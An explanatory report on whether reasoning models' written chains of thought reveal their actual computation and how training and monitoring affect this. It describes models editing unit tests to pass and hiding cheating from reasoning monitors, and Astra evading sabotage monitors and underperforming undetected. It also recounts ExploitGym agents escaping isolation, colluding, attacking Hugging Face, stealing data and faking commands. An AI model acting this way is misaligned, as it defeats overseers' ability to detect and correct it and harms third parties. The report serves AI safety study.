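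The answer usually settled abruptly. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise on a set of mathematics problems was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of that model's reasoning, depending on the problem set, but after only 13% to 23% of Google's Gemma 4's. The choice of model mattered most here, whereas Boppana and colleagues had found that question difficulty did.

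Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the decision without affecting it. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to 5. The model gave its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it.

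The numbers before the boundary clearly matter. The evidence that the later text has no effect is weaker, because the model could still read the earlier working when the researchers altered the later numbers. Altering half of the later numbers also changed 28% of the answers, so they had some effect.

Later text might also leave an answer unchanged because the model checked it and found no mistake. When someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second attempt was still useful because it could have exposed an error. To find out whether a model's checking works the same way, researchers would have to plant an error before the check and see whether the model corrects it. Scalena and colleagues warn that the later text may have uses their test can't detect.

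*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that a network's activations may indicate that a line of reasoning is unreliable, and that writing "Wait, is that correct?" puts this information into the text, where later steps can act on it. Later passes can use some earlier activations directly, so the paper goes too far in treating the information as having no effect until it is written. But writing it down makes it available to every layer.

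### A readable answer may not be a decision

A probe that seems to detect a model's conclusion may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. If a model is comparing three suspects and is about to write "Brown", its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name, whether or not it will end up accusing Brown.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They examined a small Qwen model's activations just before it first mentioned a candidate it would later reject. A probe for the next name was right 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. In another experiment, they replaced the activations at such a point with activations from just before another name. This changed the next name in 70% of cases but almost never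 changed the final answer.

This doesn't account for all early answers. On multiple-choice questions, a probe could read another Qwen model's final answer more easily than the option the model was about to mention, and could do so before the text had referred to any option. Han and colleagues could not determine why the results differed, because the model, the task and the probe had all changed. They conclude that anyone who reports an early answer should check that the probe isn't just reading the next word.

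Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Steering, or changing the activations directly, gives better evidence. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would call on outside software, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering the activations towards the opposite decision flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning often justified the new decision. So an early leaning can shape both the reasoning and the decision, though the lowest figure suggests that it sometimes has little effect.

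A model's early leaning can also be wrong. On easy questions its first guess is usually correct, so a probe that detects the guess will predict the final answer well, even if the reasoning could have overturned that guess, as it did with the Python question. Lanham and colleagues also noted that reasoning that follows a conclusion can still be faithful. But if the model had an answer early, readers can't treat the text as a live record of how it made the choice.

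### Learning from the wrong steps

If a model depends on the content of its steps, training it on irrelevant steps should make it perform worse. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained small transformers, with about 380 million weights, to write out a search before giving a path.

The search followed a standard algorithm called A*. For each square it considers, A* adds the number of moves from the start to an estimate of the distance to the goal, counted along rows and columns as if there were no walls. It then explores the square with the lowest total. A square one move from the start, with the goal five columns and three rows away, scores 1 + 8 = 9. The model had to log each square with its coordinates and both numbers, so that a program could check each line.

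Models trained only on solutions solved 10% of new mazes. Those trained on correct search logs solved 79.9%, and nearly all their correct paths came with a valid log. The researchers then paired each maze in the training data with the log for a different maze. These models solved 83.3%, and none of their logs was valid. On an unfamiliar type of maze, one such model solved 95.4%, while its counterpart trained on correct logs solved 62.1%.

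This is striking because a log from a different maze contains no useful squares. The extra tokens may have given the network room to compute in parallel, as the dots did for Pfau and colleagues' model, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it matters more for the steps to be consistent than correct. Accuracy fell when a few mismatched logs were mixed into the training data, but recovered when nearly all the logs were mismatched.

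Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using word problems that a program can also check. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine) and 21 salivary glands. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, so it has 21 manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. To keep the numbers small, the problems use arithmetic in which 23 counts as 0. Each manatee has 18 + 21 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

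A solution can reach 14 by an invalid route. If the model adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea, instead of the number of salivary glands, it still gets 21 + 18, so the arithmetic is right even though the step makes no sense.

The researchers trained models with 124 million weights on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. The table shows how often the answers were correct. Always answering 0 would score about 15%.

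| Steps in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

With steps from another problem, the model scored 81.7%, which was lower than its score with no steps at all. Most of the problems in that column were short enough to solve without writing. On longer problems the irrelevant steps were useless, so the maze result does not hold even for another small model.

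None of the text from the models that wrote scrambled steps passed the checker, but with 30% of the sentences scrambled, these models were still far more accurate than models that wrote no steps. The scrambled part kept its names and numbers, and the rest stayed in order. Text can therefore be an invalid derivation and still contain results that the model uses.

Puduppully and colleagues also checked the model trained only on correct steps. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid steps. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did, and in just over half of those solutions a reader could not spot any error without going back to the problem. Some of the correct answers were probably luck. But the steps became less trustworthy as the problems became unfamiliar, even though training had not rewarded the model for concealing anything.

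The model normally calculated only the quantities it needed, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. In another test, Puduppully and colleagues asked about an intermediate quantity instead of the original one. The model carried on towards the original quantity in only 3.7% of correct solutions to the longer standard problems, but these cases suggest that some of the apparent planning was a habit of working towards the end of the chain.

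### From small models to large ones

These small models learned only mazes or word problems in a fixed notation, so a word like "close" had only the meaning the training data gave it. Large language models learn from vast amounts of ordinary writing, which connects words and numbers to what they describe. Also, no developer is known to train a commercial model on solutions to the wrong problems.

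Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they gave Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model, further training on mazes. This makes the result less likely to be a quirk of tiny networks, but the model had still been taught to write irrelevant steps. Puduppully and colleagues say it would be unwarranted to extend their own findings directly to leading models.

The experiments show that better answers after written steps do not prove the steps are valid, in a model of any size. They do not establish whether a particular large model relies on the content of its steps, but the altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions suggest that this model does on hard mathematics.

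### When the text stops being ordinary language

If a model needs its text only to carry results forward, the text does not have to be good English. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's chains of thought often mixed languages and were hard to read. For the finished R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance.

Mixing languages in the written steps is a fairly mild problem, because a bilingual reader or a translation program can follow them. A switch of language also may not reflect any change in the computation. Anthropic's researchers found that many features in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to the same idea in several languages, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language.

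Models can use a lot of shorthand in their written steps, which makes the steps harder to read. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the steps had little effect on performance. The researchers then replaced each written number with a single special token that is meaningless to a reader. This worked better than the original text on five-digit multiplication, but less well on another kind of problem, where each token had to hold a larger number.

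A reader who knows that sums are taken modulo 23 can follow "21 + 18 = 16", but cannot follow a row of special tokens. A model can also use familiar words in a new way, which is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry a computation from one pass to the next, from reasoning text, which is those tokens read as English. It argues that researchers should not rely on the English meaning of the tokens to work out what they do.

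That is good advice about where to look for evidence, but the two readings can agree. If a model writes that a supplier charges 900 dollars and its later forward passes use that figure as the price, the English reading is correct.

### What an incomplete account can still tell a reader

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that activations explain more of a model's reasoning than its text does. It allows for exceptions, such as tasks that force a model to write out intermediate results or a plan for using tools. It also says that repeated experiments would count against this view if they showed that changing the text affected answers more than comparable changes to the activations did.

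The opposing argument is that the text can be useful without explaining everything. Suppose a shop sells one item for 36 dollars and another for 59, and a model has to price two of each. It writes that 36 + 59 = 95 and that 2 × 95 = 190. The text leaves out the two pathways that produced the 95, and a reader who assumed the model carried a one would be wrong. But if changing the written 95 to 85 makes the model answer 170, the text has correctly shown which result the model used and where. A reader can use that to find a mistake in the pricing, even though it doesn't explain how a network adds.

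Bürger and colleagues accept this standard. They describe a useful chain of thought as an abstraction that mentions the main factors behind an answer and leaves out most of the computation. They tested whether models' reasoning meets this standard, using a hard medical diagnosis task on which the models needed to write out their reasoning.

Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis in 50% of attempts when the record includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it does not. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on that detail. Using this method, the researchers estimated that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers that required a chain of thought. This influence almost never appeared in the written reasoning. A model may need many written steps to interpret the laboratory results and still take the patient's sex into account in a single pass,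 without writing anything about it.

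## How does training change what the reasoning reveals?

A diagnostic model may leave a patient's sex out of its reasoning because it never needed to write it down. Training can make such omissions more common if text that leaves something out earns a higher score. OpenAI has tried to prevent this by rewarding only the result, so that disguising the reasoning doesn't raise a model's score. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that preventing this was also the main reason OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, the first released version of o1. The company wanted "to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term", such as user complaints that would have given OpenAI a motive to train alarming passages away.

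OpenAI's 2024 explanation, quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, says that hidden reasoning lets the company "read the mind" of the model, but only "assuming it is faithful and legible". Training that rewards only results does not guarantee either property.

### The examiner who pays for acceptable thoughts

Psychologists who run think-aloud studies don't pay people for having the right thoughts, but suppose an examiner did. A student solves puzzles aloud with the answer sheet face down on the desk. The student gets 60% right by working honestly and 90% by peeking. The examiner pays a dollar for each correct answer, and may also refuse to pay whenever the student mentions the answer sheet. The table shows the student's average earnings per puzzle.

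| What the student does | Paid for correct answers | Paid for correct answers, unless the student mentions peeking |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Peeks and says so | $0.90 | $0.00 |
| Peeks and says nothing | $0.90 | $0.90 |

The first column is a simple example of Pachocki's argument. The student is rewarded for peeking but gets no extra reward for either hiding it or admitting it, so the student's candour lasts only as long as the habit of thinking aloud.

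In the second column, honest work earns more than openly peeking at the answer sheet, so a student who has never thought of peeking without mentioning it will start to work honestly. But silent peeking still earns the most, so the payments will encourage it if the student ever tries it. The examiner will see only that the transcripts no longer mention the answer sheet.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce text that scored well, so it can lead the model to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, even if the model never intended to conceal anything.

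### Penalising the reasoning

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training a model on programming jobs, as described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Each job came with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. Some of the tests were failing, and the model was rewarded for making them all pass. It was instructed not to edit the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so.

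This made cheating easy to measure. The researchers undid any changes to the tests, ran them again, and counted a solution as cheating if it had passed the edited tests but failed the originals. The measure missed other tricks, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program, so the true rate may have been higher.

When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more as training went on, and the cheating was explicit in its reasoning. By the middle of training, a monitor based on GPT-4o that read only the reasoning caught almost every case.

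The researchers then trained the model with a stricter reward, which it earned only if the tests passed and the monitor found nothing suspicious. This version wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the model reasons about several ways to fix the code and which files to check, then edits a test so that it passes whatever the code does.

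Training against the monitor did harm only after a while. Baker and colleagues compared models trained with and without the penalty by having each write up to 32 solutions to a problem and keeping the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised model's rate stayed low. By the middle of training, the unpenalised model often failed to produce any solution that the monitor accepted in 32 attempts. Using the monitor only as a filter may therefore leave a developer without an answer, but training against it may produce a bad answer that looks fine.

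The researchers could see the change because they built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating. Most developers would see only that the monitor was raising fewer alarms, which would also happen if the model had stopped cheating.

The cheating was simple, and Baker and colleagues point out that it escaped notice only because the monitor had no access to the model's actions. Anyone who looked at the code would notice an edited test. More complicated cheating may require written reasoning, which would be harder to leave out. So the experiment is strong evidence that a penalty can stop a model from mentioning misconduct without stopping the misconduct, but it does not show that a model could hide an elaborate scheme this way.

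It also complicates Ought's case for supervising the process. Baker and colleagues regard their penalty as a form of process supervision, and suggest that developers might supervise only part of the reasoning. What the supervisor checks seems to matter too. Someone marking an algebra solution can verify that each step is correct. A monitor that looks for admissions of cheating can verify that the reasoning contains none, but the model may have cheated without admitting it.

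### Accidents at three companies

Companies have sometimes trained on a model's reasoning by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a case at Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the training run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

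Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 112 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, it took 1,260 at the end and didn't mention about 459. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Most of the 61% fall would then have come from the model writing less about each shortcut it still mentioned.

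Reasoning can also become less explicit with practice, as it does in people, so the penalty may not have been the only cause. But in a comparable run at Google, where the reasoning was hidden from the grader (the software that scores the model's work), mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty the most likely explanation, although two runs are limited evidence.

OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in 2026. Graders had been able to read the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models, but OpenAI found no clear damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence, which OpenAI shared before publication. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found that scores given with and without access to the reasoning differed no more than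 scores from two slightly different versions of the grader's instructions. The models' scores on OpenAI's tests of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For a smaller related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the mistake and got a similar monitorability score.

The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and says the evidence removes about 80% of the concern about the mistake. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts. They would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning,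 and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed anything of this kind at perhaps 3%.

Even fifteen in a million can matter, because companies train leading models on an enormous scale. The reviewer guesses that this training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed even 1% of the affected scores, it would have influenced the training on 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, and it saw no substantial change in the properties it measured. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. The results are reassuring about those properties, but rare admissions might respond differently, and the reviewer would like OpenAI to test them.

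Google's and OpenAI's results are compatible. Google's grader penalised shortcuts, so a model that mentioned one was likely to lose reward. OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning but seem largely to have ignored it. The harm from mistakenly showing a grader the reasoning probably depends on what the grader checks for, as well as on how much of the reasoning it reads.

Anthropic has accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the reward calculation more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected far fewer attempts near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and a miscommunication had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4. The premise that developers rewarded only outcomes is therefore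 not quite true for several models that people use or have used.

### Pressure that arrives indirectly

Even if graders never see the reasoning, training on answers can still change it, because the same weights produce both. Suppose a company trains a model to stop telling customers that it is unsure. The weight changes that make "I'm not sure" rarer in answers may also make it rarer in the reasoning, where a monitor could have used it. Redwood Research notes that researchers have observed such spillover. The reviewer thinks spillover could easily matter more than OpenAI's mistake, and warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on direct training.

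Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote. If one model has learned to leave certain things out of its reasoning, a later model that imitates that reasoning can pick up the same omissions without being penalised itself. According to a comment on the review, imitation might do harm even when the earlier model's reasoning was candid, because it could teach the new model that reasoning should look tidy.

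Another route, which Pachocki pointed out, is that models now mix their reasoning with messages developers have to supervise. An AI agent organising a conference might reason, email a hotel, ask another agent to compare prices and then reason again. It can do some of its planning in the messages, where training has shaped what it writes.

Monitoring can itself put pressure on a model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues used their monitor during the training of a leading model to find flaws in the training tasks, which they then fixed. Suppose a model exploits 100 flaws, and 95 of them appear in its reasoning. Once developers fix those 95, only the other five can still earn it a reward, and further training will reinforce exploiting them without mentioning them. Baker and colleagues call this pressure very small and had found no evidence that it had done any harm. They also describe a pressure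 that would come from users. If people see summaries of the reasoning while choosing between two answers, and the company trains on their choices, the model will gradually learn to write reasoning that makes a pleasing summary.

Even a common technical safeguard may have an effect. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to stop a model from drifting too far from its starting point:

reward used in training = reward for the task − *β* × KL

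KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Each piece of text adds to the penalty in proportion to the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. If the original model would have written "I'll edit the test" 0.1% of the time and the trained model writes it half the time, that sentence adds ln(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2. A bland sentence whose probability rises from 40% to 50% adds only about 0.2. Editing the test also adds to the penalty, but it is rewarded, and the model may not need to write the candid sentence to get that reward.

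Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI, observed something consistent with this. They told models about weaknesses in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway. In the run with a KL penalty, the model cheated and its reasoning did not match what it did, whereas the reasoning did match in the run without the penalty. They compared only these two runs and describe the work as a small follow-up, so the penalty's effect is not settled and is worth studying further.

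Training purely on outcomes can also make a model's reasoning misleading. Pachocki writes that a model whose thoughts are generally well-intentioned can, if trained hard enough on difficult goals, learn to bend those thoughts to whatever the goal requires. This can earn the model much more reward, even if hiding its plans would not. For example, an agent that must not touch real systems might conclude from thin evidence that the system in front of it is a simulation. Its reasoning would conceal nothing and would include the conclusion it acted on, but a reader would be wrong to think the evidence had led it there.

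### Control over the reasoning text

Until recently, a second reason to trust the text was that a model might not have been able to change how its reasoning looked, even if it had an incentive to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 reasoning models. Each task combined an ordinary problem, such as a science question or a programming job, with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The score was the share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction.

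Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models usually interpreted the instruction correctly. Their reasoning often included statements that they were breaking it, but they continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

Larger models scored somewhat higher on control, but scores fell when models reasoned for longer and after more reinforcement learning. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during training in mathematics. OpenAI did not know why control was so low. Length may be part of the reason, because a model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer text. If a model has a 99% chance of following an instruction in each sentence, independently of the others, it has an 82% chance of following it throughout 20 sentences but only a 13% chance throughout 200.

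Stronger models tend to write shorter reasoning, so a fair comparison has to account for length. Even at similar lengths, GPT-6 Astra had much more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, following the instructions 60.9% of the time compared with 16.1%. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, it is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

The scores measure whether a model can change its reasoning when asked, not whether it does so to avoid a monitor, and writing in lowercase conceals nothing. OpenAI treats the test as an early warning, since a model that can't keep a single word out of its reasoning probably can't keep out a whole plan. For Astra, that reassurance mostly no longer holds on simple tasks. On harder ones, OpenAI says the model still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026)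 reports no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. *Astra is hard to monitor* praises OpenAI's statements overall but argues that they play down how much has been lost.

Capability is probably not the only thing that determines control. Cheng reported in the autumn of 2026 that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher for control than any current model, and that even weaker Gemini models tended to have more control than OpenAI's stronger ones. The test did not exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so nobody had noticed. The difference is likely due to how the companies train their models, but Cheng's comparison does not identify which part of training is responsible.

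### Rewards for informative reasoning

Baker and colleagues' penalty paid the model when the monitor found nothing. Developers can also reward reasoning that tells a reader more. Anwar and colleagues (2026) tried this by rewarding models for reasoning that was informative about their output, and monitors became more accurate as a result. One way to express how informative a text is uses conditional mutual information:

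*I*(output; reasoning | prompt) = *H*(output | prompt) − *H*(output | prompt, reasoning)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose an office assistant splits a large purchase into two orders half the time and asks for approval the other half. Someone who sees only the request has one bit of uncertainty about which it will do. If the reasoning always shows which it will do, it removes all of that uncertainty and so carries one bit. If the reasoning leaves the reader 90% sure, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so it carries about 0.53. If it reads the same in both cases, it carries none, and no monitor could use it to tell them apart.

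This reward has an advantage over the penalty, because bland text earns nothing. It discourages reasoning like that of Baker and colleagues' penalised model, which looked much the same whether or not the model was about to cheat. The reward also doesn't require developers to label examples of every kind of misconduct beforehand.

But a text can contain information that a human reader can't extract. If the assistant always wrote "Good morning" before splitting a purchase and "Hello" before asking for approval, the greeting would reveal which it was about to do, but only to someone who knew the pattern. Developers therefore still need to check that people or monitors can understand the text.

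Companies have a strong motive to train models to reason more briefly, because every token costs money. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length, and Baker and colleagues had warned that penalizing a model for long reasoning could push more of the work into its activations. In October 2026, however, Lewis-Lim and colleagues reported that training small models to reason more briefly did not always make their reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor.

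That is plausible if much of what the training removes is repetition. Scalena and colleagues found that models often go on writing long after their answer has settled, and a reader loses little if a third restatement of the same calculation is cut. But provided the answer stays the same, a reward for brevity is just as high for dropping a sentence that explains a choice as for dropping a redundant one, so a remark about a postcode or a familiar company name is easy to drop.

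## How much do readers learn from the reasoning in practice?

Developers hoped that overseers could learn things from a model's written reasoning that they could not learn from its answers and actions. One way to test this is to show the reasoning to one monitor, withhold it from another, and compare how much misconduct each finds. Baker and colleagues ran this test while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model, which was related to o1 and o3-mini.

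The model had to write code that passed a set of tests. During training it found two ways to cheat that worked on almost any task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Two monitors, both based on the weaker model GPT-4o, checked for cheating. One received only the model's commands and final output, while the other also received its reasoning.

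| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both combined | Alarms that matched one of the two hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Access to the reasoning cut the share of missed cheating from 40% to 5%, while the share of alarms that were correct changed little. The last column probably understates both monitors' performance, because it counts an alarm about any other kind of cheating as a mistake. The monitor that read the reasoning also flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them, and it detected tricks that worked only on particular problems, such as recovering the reference solution from leftover files.

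Baker and colleagues could calculate these rates only because they knew about both hacks and could find them with a simple text search. They could not do the same for hacks nobody had identified. The researchers had the impression that the monitor missed few hacks, but people who rely on a monitor have trouble noticing what it misses.

### Scoring a monitor

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published a much broader set of tests, of three kinds, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In an intervention test, which is a cue experiment, a monitor has to tell whether the cue influenced the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to tell which route the model took to solve a problem that has only a few possible routes, such as a proof that requires one of a handful of theorems. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something that the researchers can check independently,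 such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. If the task is impossible and the model's code passes anyway, the model must have cheated.

They score monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 10 of the honest ones. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged runs at random, half the time, would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flagged everything would catch all the cheating but score 0, because it would never clear an honest run.

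This score does not depend on how often a model misbehaves, which makes it easier to compare models. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of cheating runs and 99% of honest ones always scores 0.98. A common alternative, F1, combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For the same monitor, F1 would be 0.99 if half the runs involved cheating, but only 0.66 if 1% did.

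The drawback of g-mean² is that it doesn't show how many false alarms people would have to deal with. In the last example, half of the monitor's 198 alarms would be false. Serious misbehaviour can be much rarer than in that example. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would have added about 540 false alarms.

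Guan and colleagues found that a monitor with only the reasoning did much better than one with only the actions and final answers. A monitor with all three generally did best. Scores also rose as models wrote longer reasoning, presumably because monitors had more evidence. Developers can therefore choose a small model that reasons at length over a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation and performs slightly worse. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

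Results varied between tests. According to OpenAI's summary, monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). This fits the earlier experiments with hints and passing remarks, since a model can agree with someone without planning.

These scores also depend partly on the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French to a monitor that doesn't understand it. A low score can therefore mean that the text lacks the evidence or that the monitor failed to find it. Stronger monitors did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning helped more when the monitors could read the other model's chain of thought.

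### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the December tests, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of text. The difference was especially large when both models used medium effort, because Astra wrote much less than Sol and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing.

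Most of the decline came from this brevity. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning texts of similar length. The gap remained on two tests, including one with health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. On impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code tidying, while Sol more openly described it as getting round a restriction. OpenAI does not consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but it misled the monitor either way.

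Monitors that could read the reasoning, alone or with the actions, still did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. Both models hid the same confidential figures in a document. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions. When monitors could see both reasoning and actions, they generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

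The reasoning was less useful when OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems and hide the sabotage. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning, while monitors that could see its actions caught far more of the sabotage. When a specialised monitor saw both, Astra almost never escaped detection. In one exception, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and described the change as a permitted test. OpenAI's working system also sometimes failed to give sabotage the top priority level, the one that alerts the security team.

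So neither kind of evidence is better in general. A model has to issue commands to disable a monitor, and those commands are evidence against it whether or not it writes down a reason. But no command shows that a hint influenced an answer, or that a model failed a test on purpose. OpenAI makes the same point about deliberate underperformance, which looks just like inability if nobody can read the reasoning. Even when monitors designed to catch this could read its reasoning, Astra could underperform on request without being detected.

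### What the text added after a break-in

Monitors are meant to catch misconduct as it happens. Reasoning text can also help people understand an incident afterwards, which Taylor and colleagues treat as the other half of oversight. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, each AI agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts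 of the agents' actions and raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

The agents uploaded malicious datasets, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data. Many of them had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. According to their reasoning, they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how it worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check. From the actions alone, a reader might have thought that the agents were stealing answers.

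METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 attackers who joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30, though the two motives overlap and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The attackers also set up software to report back on the scorer after an agent had submitted its work, which supports the overall result.

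The reasoning also showed that the agents knew the attack was not part of their task. An investigator who saw only the commands might have concluded that they had mistaken Hugging Face for a legitimate target. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR checked a sample for this and found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the exercise. Another agent stayed out of the attack because it decided the activity was malicious, a reason investigators could not have learned from a log of its actions.

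The reasoning was in one respect more reliable than the record of actions. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had faked commands, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted in its reasoning that the fake had worked. The fakes METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that they may have learned to disregard the possibility that scorers would read it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

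The investigators could not read most of this text themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers were based on. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and often adopted the attackers' point of view. For example, one attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the agents' analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Some of the raw reasoning was also so hard to understand that METR marked parts of its paraphrases as guesses.

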